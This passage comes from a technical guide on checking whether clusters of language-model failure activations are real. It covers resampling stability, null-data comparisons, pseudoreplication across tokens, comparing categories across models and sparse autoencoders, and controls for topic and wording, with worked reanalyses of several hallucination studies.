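This can show how stable each cluster is, as well as the whole grouping. Masoero and colleagues describe a common measure, the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of members two clusters share divided by the number that belong to either. If an original cluster has 20 of the drawn failures and its best match in the new run has 24, with 16 in common, the coefficient is 16/28, or 0.57. The cluster's score is its average coefficient over all runs. If two clusters nearly always come back and a third rarely does, the team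 could keep the two and drop the third.

Consensus clustering measures how often each pair of failures falls into the same cluster. If two failures are both in the sample in 80 runs and share a cluster in 60 of them, their consensus value is 0.75. The values for all pairs form a matrix. If the clustering is perfectly stable, every value is 0 or 1, and the matrix shows solid blocks along its diagonal once similar rows are placed next to each other. The algorithm can't consistently place failures that have many intermediate values.

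*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit for Python and R that combines several of these checks. In each round, CARVE draws two random subsamples, clusters both, and computes the adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings on the items they share. It also trains a classifier on the clusters of one subsample and tests whether its predictions match a separate clustering of the items left out. By default, it selects the largest number of clusters, k, whose average stability is within one standard error of the best. If the averages for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.84, 0.83 and 0.70, with a standard error of 0.02, it selects 3.

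Wycik and colleagues tested CARVE on six kinds of simulated data, including curved and heavy-tailed clusters, and it usually matched or beat the silhouette and the gap statistic. On gene activity data from mouse stem cells at four stages of development, the silhouette indicated two clusters, while CARVE's classifier test indicated four, which largely matched the stages. The stability score did not clearly indicate any number of clusters on those data.

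All the simulated datasets had five clusters, so they don't show how CARVE behaves on data with no clusters. The default classifier, a random forest with 100 trees, did worse as the number of dimensions grew, so a team should reduce the dimensions of its activations or supply another classifier. The toolkit treats each row of its input as a separate observation, so the team should give it one row per prompt.

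### Why a stable grouping may not be real

Consensus matrices can show clear clusters in data that has none. Suppose k-means splits random subsets of 80 of the 100 draws from a single normal distribution used in earlier examples into two clusters. The cut stays near zero and moves by only about 0.08 from one subset to the next. About 87 of the 100 points are far enough from the cut that they almost never change sides, so the matrix shows two clear blocks.

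The problem also occurs in realistic data. Data simulated from a single Gaussian, with the same correlations between genes as in a set of brain tumours, yield crisp blocks for two, three and four clusters, and the four blocks look as sharp as those from the real tumours. It doesn't help to pick out the genes that best distinguish the four groups and look for the same pattern in new data. Correlated genes stay correlated, so the pattern reappears in other simulated datasets without groups. A team could make the same mistake if it describes its clusters by their most distinctive sparse autoencoder features, finds those features active together in new failures, and takes this as evidence that the clusters are real.

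Some studies choose the number of clusters, k, that gives the lowest share of pairs with intermediate values in the consensus matrix. This score is biased towards larger values of k, according to R-universe's *M3C*, the page for a package that compares consensus matrices with simulated data.

Prediction strength can fail in the same way. Its 2/3 limit assumes a round cluster, which has no preferred direction for the cut. When the activations vary mostly along one direction, k-means cuts across that direction every time. In the extreme case of draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, the expected prediction strength at k = 2 is roughly 0.7 with 100 points, 0.88 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000. The data have no groups, but the larger samples pass the 0.8 threshold because the cut moves less from sample to sample.

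*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains the general result, which Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. If an idealized k-means always finds the best solution, and there is only one best solution for a given k, the clustering becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not k is the right number. It stays unstable only if several solutions are equally good, which usually requires a symmetry that real data rarely have.

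In practice, k-means can get stuck in different solutions depending on its random start, and von Luxburg argues that this can be helpful. If the data has two well-separated groups and k = 3, some starts will split one group and some the other, and this disagreement shows that k is too large. But most teams run k-means from many starts and keep only the best result, as Akarlar did, which hides much of the disagreement.

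With a limited sample, stability depends mostly on how many points lie near the boundaries between clusters. A stability check therefore tends to reveal when k is too large but not when it is too small. Suppose three equally common failure types lie along a line at 0, 4 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 3, k-means puts one boundary at 2, between the two nearest types. With k = 2, it merges those types and puts the boundary at 7, where points are about 24 times sparser than at 2. The two-cluster result is therefore more stable, even though it combines two kinds of failure.

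In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) address this by requiring that the clustering be stable and that no cluster can itself be split in a stable way. In the example, the merged cluster would fail because it splits reliably into two. They perturb the data by adding random noise, since resampling changes too little when the sample is large. Too much noise will blur two nearby types into one, so they try a range of levels.

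A simpler safeguard is to run the full split-half procedure on null datasets simulated from a single Gaussian, as in the earlier test for groups, and compare the stability scores. A prediction strength of 0.88 is no evidence of groups if the simulated datasets also average 0.88. Von Luxburg describes several such corrections but says that in her experience they often make no difference, and that nobody has compared them thoroughly. Comparing against null data still seems well worth doing for activations, where one direction can dominate.

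### Three types of hallucination in GPT-2

Korun's taxonomy of hallucinations shows how repetition can mislead when the prompts stay the same. The three proposed types are:

- **Centre drift (type 1).** The context is weak, and the model drifts towards generic words.
- **Wrong well (type 2).** The model commits to a coherent but wrong meaning, such as the wrong sense of an ambiguous word.
- **Coverage gap (type 3).** The prompt combines ideas that the model never met together in training, so its output fits none of the clusters.

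Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, used 15 prompts per type to try to induce each type in GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model. Type 1 prompts were fragments such as "It is", type 2 prompts were ambiguous openings such as "The bank announced record levels of", and type 3 prompts were obscure phrases such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". The model generated 60 tokens from each prompt, or 900 per type, and Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

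Korun compared each generated token's fixed embedding and the last-layer activation that produced it with 40 cluster centres. For each vector, Korun measured its length, its highest similarity to any centre, and its average similarity to the nearest five. Korun computed the clusters only once, from other data, so the 20 runs tested the effect of new text but not whether repeating the clustering would produce the same clusters.

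Type 3 was the most distinctive. Its last-layer vectors were the shortest in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference was significant in only four runs against type 1 and three against type 2. Its fixed embeddings were longer than those of the other types, and this difference was significant in 13 runs against type 1 and 18 against type 2. Korun attributes the longer embeddings to rarer words in the output, but acknowledges that the result may reflect vocabulary rather than a kind of failure, because the type 3 prompts also contain rare or invented words.

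No measurement, in either kind of vector, distinguished Types 1 and 2 in more than 3 of the 20 runs. Korun also used the taxonomy to define a zone for each type and counted how many tokens landed in the right one. In the last layer, an average of 18.5% did. This is about what chance would give, since nearly half of the tokens fell in no zone and placing the rest in zones at random would have put about 17.5% of all tokens in the right one.

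This result isn't strong evidence against the taxonomy. The experiment compared three kinds of prompt, but nobody checked that each kind produced the intended type of hallucination, and some may not have. In a published sample, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible reading.

### Tokens are not independent observations

Korun ran each statistical test twice, once with the 900 tokens per type as the observations and once with the 15 prompt averages. In the last layer, the token-level tests were significant 4 to 16 times as often as the prompt-level tests. The largest gap was for the highest similarity to a cluster centre, which differed significantly between types 2 and 3 in 80% of runs at the token level and 5% at the prompt level.

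This error is called pseudoreplication. Tokens from the same prompt share a subject and a style, so each one adds little new information about the type. With $m$ tokens per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between tokens from the same prompt, $N$ tokens are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the correlation is only 0.1, the 900 tokens are worth 900/6.9, or about 130. A test that counts all 900 underestimates the random error by a factor of 2.6. It would find a significant difference between two identical types in about 46% of experiments instead of 5%.

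Korun suggests that other researchers should expect the same 4-to-16-fold inflation, but the amount of inflation depends on the text's length and the strength of the correlation. With 600 tokens per prompt and the same correlation of 0.1, the false-positive rate in the example would rise to about 80%.

### A result that 20 seeds did not catch

The prompt-level tests can still give wrong results if the prompts are unrepresentative. In the follow-up study that whitened the activations, Korun first used the same 15 prompts per type. The strongest result was for entropy, which here measures how evenly a vector's similarity is spread over the clusters. It differed significantly between types in 90% of the 20 seeds. Korun then added 15 more varied prompts per type, and the figure fell to 5%, the rate chance alone would produce.

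The 20 seeds couldn't reveal the problem because every run used the same prompts. Suppose that prompts of every type have the same true average entropy but vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and that generating new text adds noise of 0.3 per prompt. By chance, the 15 prompts chosen for one type average 0.9 higher than those chosen for another. New seeds move this difference by only about 0.11, so it is significant in about 86% of runs. If 15 more prompts per type show no difference, the combined difference halves to 0.45 and is significant in only about 12% of runs.

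The types were still separated on the larger set of prompts, but less clearly. The highest similarity to any cluster centre averaged 0.180 for type 2, 0.172 for type 1 and 0.168 for type 3, which is the order the taxonomy predicts. The difference between types 2 and 3 was significant in 60% of seeds, or 40% after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between types 1 and 2 was significant in 35% of seeds, or 15% after correction.

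Korun emphasises that type 2 scored higher than type 3 in all 20 runs. That consistency adds little evidence, because a chance difference between the two sets of prompts would also point the same way in nearly every run. The 30 prompts include the original 15, so this isn't a test on entirely new inputs. The measurement became the main result only after the entropy result failed to hold up, although it fits the definition of the types better than entropy does.

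Korun attributes the weak separation of types 1 and 2 to GPT-2-small being too small to represent the distinction clearly, and predicts that the gap will widen in larger models. None of these experiments tested that prediction. The difference could also have been hidden in a few of the principal components, but separate tests on six bands of components didn't find it. The results are equally compatible with there being no such distinction, or with prompts that failed to induce it.

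The studies may also have been too small. Korun measures effects by the chance that a prompt of one type scores higher than a prompt of another, minus the chance that it scores lower. The effect for vector length in the first experiment was 0.28, and Korun estimates that 30 or more prompts per type would give at least an 80% chance of a significant result for an effect that size. Under the usual large-sample formula, 30 prompts per type give only about a 46% chance, and reaching 80% takes about 67. The difference between types 1 and 2 was smaller, at 0.21, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 120 prompts per type.

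### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis should be whatever the team would have to collect again to test its claim. If the claim is about prompts in general, the unit is the prompt, and more tokens or seeds don't add units. Extra seeds still make each prompt's measurement more precise. With 30 prompts per type and 20 seeds, the team can average each prompt's results over all the seeds and run one test on the 30 averages per type, instead of counting how many of 20 overlapping tests were significant.

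Prompts that share a template sometimes need to be treated as a single unit. If a team generates 200 date questions by putting different dates into five sentence templates, clusters that merely follow the templates will get a high prediction strength, because the same templates appear on both sides of the split. The team should keep all the prompts from a template on the same side, and resample whole templates when it draws bootstrap samples. With only five templates, it can't learn much about new wordings from either method, so it would do better to write 40 templates with five dates each.

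## Looking for the same categories in other models

Failure categories that reappear on new prompts may still be specific to one model. A team can check this by repeating the study on a second model, but it can't compare the two sets of cluster centres directly because each model has its own coordinate system. Even two models with the same design and training data can encode the same distinction along different directions, because their training starts from different random weights.

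Suppose one training run puts the centres of two kinds of failure at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and another run puts the same two at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each network's later layers are trained to use its own coordinates, so the two networks can behave identically. But each centre in the first run is about 4.2 from both centres in the second, so the distances can't show which centres match. Networks of different designs may not even have the same number of dimensions.

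The team can compare two models by checking which inputs fall together in each, learning a map between their internal states, or comparing how the failures in each cluster behave. Several training runs of one model design are an easy place to start. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides 10 runs at each of five model sizes.

### Comparing which failures fall together

The simplest method needs only the cluster labels:

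1. Run both models on the same prompts.
2. Cluster all of each model's failures separately, with the same rules for choosing the layer, the scaling and the number of clusters.
3. Take the prompts that both models got wrong and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of labels.

The index averages 0 for a single comparison of unrelated groupings, but averages higher if the team reports the best of several comparisons. Suppose the team compares every layer of a 28-layer model with every layer of a 32-layer model and reports the best match. With 100 shared failures in two equal groups, one comparison of unrelated groupings usually gives an index within 0.03 of zero, but the best of 896 independent comparisons averages about 0.11. The real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers give similar clusters, so the comparisons aren't independent.

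Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found the same problem in scores that measure how similarly two networks represent a set of inputs. They correct for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the networks, repeating the whole search over layers, and comparing the best real score with the best shuffled ones. After this correction, the apparent convergence of image and language models largely disappeared on measures of overall structure. The inputs that were near neighbours in one model were still near neighbours in the other more often than chance would predict.

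K-means depends on distances across the whole dataset, so it could miss agreement between models about which failures are closest to each other. To check for this, the team can find each failure's ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many are the same. With 100 shared failures, an average of 10/99, or about 10%, of the neighbours would match by chance.

### Failures that only one model makes

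Two models rarely fail on exactly the same prompts, and the prompts they both get wrong are not a representative sample of each model's failures. Suppose model A makes 200 errors, 120 on obscure facts and 80 on date arithmetic. Model B fails on 90% of those fact questions but only 10% of those date questions. The shared failures are then 108 fact questions and 8 date questions, so the share of date errors falls from 40% to 7%. K-means could easily miss a group that small, so the team should cluster all of each model's failures and use the shared ones only for the comparison.

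When two models fail on the same question, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong on a multiple-choice leaderboard. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on one country's law, the figure was 87%. Some of these questions may have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and a comparison limited to shared failures gives such questions extra weight. It also discards information about which models fail, which is what Saban mainly used to form clusters.

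The clearest way to report the selection is a table that treats "correct" as one more category. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, provide the numbers for one. They asked each model every question three times and counted it as a failure if no answer was right. A failure was a "ghost" if the model repeated the same wrong answer at least twice, and "flickering" if the wrong answers all differed. These categories come from the answers rather than from activations, but the comparison works the same way. For 600 questions and two models, LLaDA and Dream, the counts were:

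| | Dream correct | Dream ghost | Dream flickering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA correct | 194 | 9 | 16 |
| LLaDA ghost | 27 | 67 | 181 |
| LLaDA flickering | 7 | 17 | 82 |

At least one model failed on 406 questions, and both failed on 347. Restricting the comparison to those 347 changed the mix of categories only a little. Ghosts make up 71% of LLaDA's shared failures and 79% of the 34 failures that only LLaDA made.

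The two models put 43% of the shared failures in the same category, compared with the 39% expected by chance from how common each category is in each model. The question is therefore a very weak predictor of whether both models will repeat their error. Some of the disagreement is noise, because three answers are a small sample. When Darshan and colleagues used 18 answers from LLaDA instead of three, about 21% of the labels changed. If the true categories were identical in both models and each model's labels had independent errors at that rate, about 33% of the questions would still change category. In fact 57% did, and most of these were ghost in LLaDA and flickering in Dream, which repeats itself less.

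### Carrying the labels across with a map

The team can also translate one model's activations into the other's coordinates:

1. Run both models on text unrelated to the failures. Tokenizers split text differently, so record activations only at points where both models have just finished a token.
2. Fit a map from model B's activations to model A's.
3. Check on new text that the map takes B's activation for a passage close to A's activation for the same passage.
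4. Map B's failures into A's space and assign each one to the nearest of A's cluster centres.
5. Compare these labels with the clusters found in B separately.

A common choice for the map is ridge regression, which finds the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert M h^B_i - h^A_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

where $h^A_i$ and $h^B_i$ are the two models' activations for passage $i$, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the entries in $M$. The unrelated text is essential, because with fewer failures than dimensions a linear map can usually match the two sets of activations exactly even if someone has shuffled the pairs. An advantage of this method is that it uses all of B's failures, including those on questions A gets right.

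Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a more elaborate version in which several models share one space. They used activations from four models to train probes in that space to recognise eight behaviours and topics of text, plus sentiment. They then connected a fifth model, OLMo, without labels from it. The probes' average AUROC was 0.959 on OLMo, against 0.966 on the original four, so labels can transfer well between models.

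However, the researchers had first excluded models that a simple linear map couldn't align with a reference model. The map found the matching passage at least 90% of the time for some candidates and at most 5% of the time for the others. If a map fails, the team can't use this method to compare the two models and still doesn't know whether their failures differ.

Even a successful map between two models' activations is weak evidence that the models make an error in the same way. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained maps that picked the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases for three pairs of models. He then inserted the mapped activations into the second model while it generated text. The output moved towards the original question in only one pair, where it did so in 23% of 30 trials, compared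 with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. The experiment was small, and the insertion method may have been too crude for the other two pairs.

A team can also train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for several models, but the training can create the agreement the team is looking for. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of features on four small language models. An earlier method, SPARC, produced higher correlations between models than theirs when the active features were selected jointly across models, but it did worse when they were selected separately for each model. A team that uses a shared dictionary should therefore encode each model's failures separately before clustering them.

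### Comparing how the categories behave

Categories can match even if the two models fail on different questions. The team can describe each cluster by how its failures respond to a fixed list of changes, then look for clusters with similar profiles. For the date questions used in earlier examples, the results might be:

| | Fixed by supplying the month lengths | Fixed by saying not to count the first day |
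|---|---|---|
| Model A, cluster 1 | 70% | 5% |
| Model A, cluster 2 | 8% | 65% |
| Model B, cluster 1 | 10% | 58% |
| Model B, cluster 2 | 62% | 6% |

Cluster 1 in model A corresponds to cluster 2 in model B. The team can add activation changes to the list, as long as it chooses the equivalent change in each model without looking at the profiles. The best pairing of several clusters will look fairly good by chance, so the team also needs a control, such as shuffling B's failures among its clusters, recomputing the profiles and finding the best pairing again.

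The ghost and flickering categories show why profiles are useful. Their membership differed greatly between LLaDA and Dream, but Darshan and colleagues found that ghosts were harder to detect in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. This is partly true by definition, because the detectors looked for variation between answers and ghosts are failures with little variation. When the researchers assigned the categories using one set of LLaDA's answers and tested detection on another, the difference was clear on two datasets and weak on the third.

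### Unstable tools and unstable models

If clusters of SAE features don't match between two models, the models may fail differently, or the SAEs may have divided similar activations in different ways. SAEs do this even on a single model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. An SAE uses one vector to detect each feature and another to write it back into the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs twice, once by each kind of vector, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

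By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so even an interpretable feature may not recur in another SAE.

The share of matching features depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one of their setups, the share rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although even the SAE trained on the least data preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on the most.

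Some SAE features remain unstable even with more training data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. With ten times as much training data, the share of these unstable features levelled off at around 8%.

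The unstable features didn't recur individually, but together they covered much the same directions in every run. The SAEs apparently learned the same region of activation space but divided it into different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, meaning several explanations fit the data equally well, and distinguishes it from random error that more data would reduce. Clustering the activations that an SAE reconstructs is therefore probably safer than clustering its lists of active features.

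Selecting only the most important features can make the instability worse. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The cause was a single direction that held most of the variance, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training the SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The language models were the same throughout, so differences between them could not explain the mismatch. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features recurred even after the correction.

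To separate differences between models from variation caused by random seeds, the team should repeat the analysis within each model, with new seeds for the SAE and the clustering, before comparing models. Suppose repeats within each model agree with an adjusted Rand index of 0.60. An index of 0.55 between models would mean they agree almost as well as the method allows, and an index of 0.10 would suggest a real difference. But if repeats within each model agree at only 0.15, an index of 0.10 between models gives almost no information about whether the models differ.

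### Grouping the same inputs by text alone

The same categories may appear in several models simply because the models were given the same prompts. Ognev and colleagues found that one dictionary could describe four models nearly as well as separate dictionaries could. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAE features cover similar spaces in different language models. If models represent the content of text in similar ways, clusters that follow topic or wording will probably reappear in every model the team tries.

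As a control, the team can group the same failures by their text, without using either model, by clustering word counts or the output of a separate text encoder into the same number of clusters as before. It then shuffles model B's cluster labels among failures in the same text group and recomputes the agreement with model A. Shuffling preserves any relationship between the text groups and each model's clusters but breaks any further link between the two models' clusters.

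Suppose 200 shared failures form two text groups of 100. In each model, cluster 1 contains 80 failures from the first text group and 20 from the second. If the models have nothing in common beyond the text, they will put about 136 of the 200 failures in matching clusters. This gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.13, which is far enough above zero that an ordinary test would find significant agreement. If the models instead match on 160 failures, the index is 0.36. Shuffling within the text groups would move the count of 136 by only about 5 in either direction, so a count of 160 would be strong evidence of something beyond these text groups.

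The control depends on how well the text is grouped. A text encoder might separate history from geography but miss a difference in date format, so the team should try several groupings. If the team recorded the activations after the model answered, the text should include the answer, since different models often give the same wrong answer.

### What each result means

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
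|---|---|
| Models agree nearly as well as repeats within one model, and better than the text control | They share a distinction that the text groups don't explain |
| Models agree no better than the text control | The clusters may only describe the prompts |
| Repeats within each model agree, but the models don't | The clusters are specific to each model |
| Repeats within each model disagree | The tools are too unstable to compare the models |

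A category that appears in only one model can still be a real fault. If a team fine-tunes a model to treat every month as 30 days long, its users need to know about that fault even if no other model has it. Not finding the category in other models counts against the claim that language models in general fail in this way, but not against the claim that the original model does.

Agreement between many models is also weaker evidence when their training data overlaps. Five models that learned from web pages repeating the same false claim may all make the same error, so their agreement doesn't count as five independent tests. Comparing training runs that share a dataset can't rule out the data as the cause. Models with different training data would make a better test, though companies often don't disclose what they used.

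## Ruling out topic and wording as the explanation

The most common rival explanation for failure categories is that the clusters only reflect the topic and wording of the questions. Such clusters can still reappear on new prompts and in other models. Activations contain much information about a text's topic and wording, and most models fail more often on some topics than on others. Clusters of activations will therefore tend to have different failure rates even if the model goes wrong in the same way every time.

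Suppose a model answers 200 questions about law and 200 about cooking. It gets 60% of the law questions and 10% of the cooking questions wrong, always because it never learned the relevant fact. K-means splits the activations into two clusters that mostly follow the subject:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 108 of 180 wrong (60%) | 12 of 20 wrong (60%) |
| Cooking | 2 of 20 wrong (10%) | 18 of 180 wrong (10%) |
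| All questions | 110 of 200 wrong (55%) | 30 of 200 wrong (15%) |

Within each subject, the two clusters have the same failure rate, so knowing the cluster doesn't help predict failure once the subject is known. Someone who saw only the bottom row could still mistake cluster 1 for a failure state. If the team had clustered only the failures, it would have found separate groups of law errors and cooking errors with the same cause.

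### Labels written before the clustering

The cheapest check is to compare the clusters with labels that existed before anyone ran the clustering. Akarlar's hallucination study on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much this can change the picture. His five clusters explain 55% of the variance in hallucination rate between prompts, but the six categories in which he wrote the prompts are an obvious alternative. Akarlar lists the number of hallucinations in 20 answers for every prompt, so anyone can work out what the categories explain:

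$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar r_g-\bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of hallucinations for prompt $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over all prompts (exactly 10), and $n_g$ and $\bar r_g$ are the size and average of category $g$.

| Category | Prompts | Average hallucinations out of 20 | $n_g(\bar r_g-\bar r)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 14 | 4.57 | 413 |
| False premise | 14 | 9.93 | 0 |
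| Invented entity | 22 | 17.86 | 1,360 |
| Leading question | 3 | 2.33 | 176 |
| Several steps | 4 | 0.00 | 400 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 1.75 | 272 |

The last column adds up to about 2,620 and the denominator is 3,490, so the categories explain 75% of the variance. Six groups have a slight advantage over five, but the figures are still 73% and 52% after the standard correction for the number of groups. (The 40% that Akarlar reports for six clusters may be too low, since the test statistic beside it implies about 49%.)

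A prompt's category also predicts its hallucination rate better than its activation did. Akarlar trained a linear probe to predict each prompt's rate from its activation, using the other 60 prompts as training data. At the best layer, the probe's predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.78. Guessing the average rate of the other prompts in the same category gives a correlation of 0.84. With so few prompts, the probe probably missed some of the information in the activations, but recognising the category could be enough to explain its performance.

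The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the categories is 0.65, and 51 of the 61 prompts belong to the most common category in their cluster. This agreement doesn't prove that the clusters reflect only wording, because Akarlar designed the categories to trigger hallucination through different mechanisms. Category, wording and suspected mechanism change together in his prompts, so the data can't separate them.

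Checking the clusters against the prompts also shows that the name of the "retrieval" cluster is misleading. It contains six factual prompts with an average hallucination rate of 7%. That average and the small spread around it match the six prompts of the form "The 23rd President of the United States", so those are almost certainly its members. The model completed them correctly in only 2 of 120 tries and hallucinated in 9. The scoring, which searched for expected words, put the other 109 answers in neither class, so the low hallucination rate doesn't show that the model retrieved the facts.

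### Clustering the text alone

When there are no labels, the team can cluster the text itself, as in the comparison between models, and check whether similar groups appear.

Goudarzi and colleagues ran this check on their clusters of maths solutions. They represented each solution by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and clustered those in the same way as the internal recordings. Of the text clusters, 82% drew more than 70% of their members from one topic, compared with 37% of the clusters from internal recordings. The adjusted Rand index with the topic labels was 0.38 for text and 0.10 for the recordings. (Both percentages are somewhat inflated, because one of the five problem sources has only one topic.)

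So the internal clusters don't simply repeat the topics. They could still follow some other property of the text, such as its length or style, and the researchers don't report how closely the two clusterings agree. They also reduce each part of the network to three numbers, two for the average size of its activations and one that also uses gradients. This discards most of the information about content, so clusters of full activation vectors would probably follow topic more closely.

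A similar baseline helps test claims that activations predict failure. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's pre-answer activations to predict whether it would succeed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.47 for predictions from word counts and 0.27 for predictions from question length.

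Activations didn't always predict success better than the text did. In Akarlar's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone predicted success on maths problems with an AUROC of 0.73, while the linear probe reached 0.68. When the target was the majority vote of five answers instead of a single answer, the probe was clearly better, at 0.85 against 0.69. Without a text baseline, a team can't know which result applies to its own probe.

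### Repeating the analysis at the earliest layer

Clusters that already appear at the first layer probably reflect the input. Most of the signal in Akarlar's probe was present at layer 0, where its correlation with the hallucination rates was 0.62. The correlation rose to about 0.75 by layer 5 and 0.78 at layer 15.

Akarlar attributes the early signal to the token embeddings and positions. But he recorded the activations after each layer's attention step, so the last token had already received some information from the rest of the prompt. The average of the prompt's token embeddings would be a cleaner baseline.

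The rise from 0.62 to 0.78 could mean that the middle layers compute something about the risk of hallucination, or that they represent the prompt's category more clearly, since the category alone gives 0.84. The team can tell these apart by repeating the analysis at each layer within a single category.

### Testing within one topic

A within-topic test holds the topic constant and checks whether the activations still correlate with failure. In Akarlar's data they mostly don't, and only the factual prompts showed a noticeable correlation (+0.45).

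The lack of a clear correlation for invented entities and false premises is weaker evidence against the clusters than it looks. With 22 prompts, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant only about two-thirds of the time, and with 14 prompts, less than half the time. For the invented entities, nearly a third of the variation in hallucination rate is also due to chance from sampling only 20 answers.

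The factual result has a different problem, because its 14 prompts use only three templates, about presidents, capitals and chemical elements. Guessing the average of the other prompts with the same template gives a correlation of 0.33 without any activations. With so few prompts, that is too close to the 0.45 obtained with activations to suggest that they add anything.

Akarlar also pooled the factual and false-premise prompts and found a significant correlation of 0.43. He takes this as a sign that some signal remains after partly controlling for category. But the pooled test still mixes two categories, whose average hallucination rates are 23% and 50%. A prompt's category alone gives a correlation of 0.33 by the same method.

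He cautions that the signal lies mainly in differences between his regimes, and that the activations don't distinguish risky prompts from safe ones within a regime. He prefers the interpretation that the model commits to a regime when it processes the prompt. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the activations reflect the kind of prompt and some kinds are harder.

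A better within-topic test needs far more prompts per topic, with a mix of right and wrong answers in each. Comparing sentences within a single problem is stricter. Okcu and colleagues did this with the grid-world agent described earlier, comparing sentences where the model settled on a move with sentences at similar positions in the same decision. The grid and the task were identical, so neither could explain why some clusters were more common when the model settled on a move. The wording of the sentences still could, because the clusters that became more common tended to contain sentences about solving and answering, while those that became rarer tended to contain sentences about reading the grid.

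Testing on a different subject also helps. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes to detect hallucinations on general knowledge, maths and medical questions. The probes worked well on the kind of data they were trained on, but reliable transfer to substantially different datasets remained difficult. This could be because the probes partly detect the subject, or because the signs of hallucination differ between subjects.

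### Patching between runs of the same prompt

Akarlar used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. He tested eight prompts that sometimes produced a correct answer and sometimes a hallucination. He copied the activation just after the first generated token from one kind of run to the same point in the other. Putting a hallucinated run's activation into a correct run corrupted the answer in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse corrected a hallucination in at most 33.3%. He concludes that hallucination is easy to trigger but hard to correct.

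Those two figures are the best of 28 layers, with 24 trials at each. The averages over all layers were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction. If every layer's true rates equaled these averages, the highest of 28 measurements would still be around 87% for corruption and 31% for correction by chance. So the data give no reason to think that layer 20 or layer 24, where the peaks occurred, is special. When he repeated the layer-20 patch in two other experiments, it corrupted between 58% and 67% of answers.

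The controls apply only to correction. A fresh answer to the same prompt was correct 10.4% of the time. Inserting a correct run's activation from a different prompt gave 12.5%, and so did inserting one from another hallucinated run of the same prompt. The 33.3% correction rate is significantly above 10.4% (p = 0.025) but narrowly misses significance against 12.5% (p = 0.056), and neither p-value is adjusted for testing 28 layers. These control rates count correct answers, so they can't serve as a baseline for corruption. That would require measuring how often a correct run goes wrong when it receives an activation from another correct run.

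Comparing runs of the same prompt is a good way to rule out topic, since the question is identical. But these experiments can't test the five clusters, because Akarlar clustered the activations from before the first generated token. At that point, all runs of a prompt have exactly the same activation, so the correct and hallucinated runs are always in the same cluster, and the clusters can't explain why their outcomes differ.

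### Minimally edited inputs

The most informative check is to change one property of the input and leave the rest alone. For false premises, a team could combine two rivers with two continents:

| | "... flows through Europe," | "... flows through South America," |
|---|---|---|
| "Since the Amazon ..." | False | True |
| "Since the Danube ..." | True | False |

Each river and each continent appears in one true and one false prompt, so no single word reveals which premises are false. If the prompts cluster by river or continent, the clusters reflect the subject. If all four prompts stay together, the cluster probably reflects the sentence form. If the two false prompts consistently separate from the two true ones across many such sets, the activations contain information about whether the premise is false. The team should also record whether the model fails on each version, because an edit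 can change the cluster without changing the answer.

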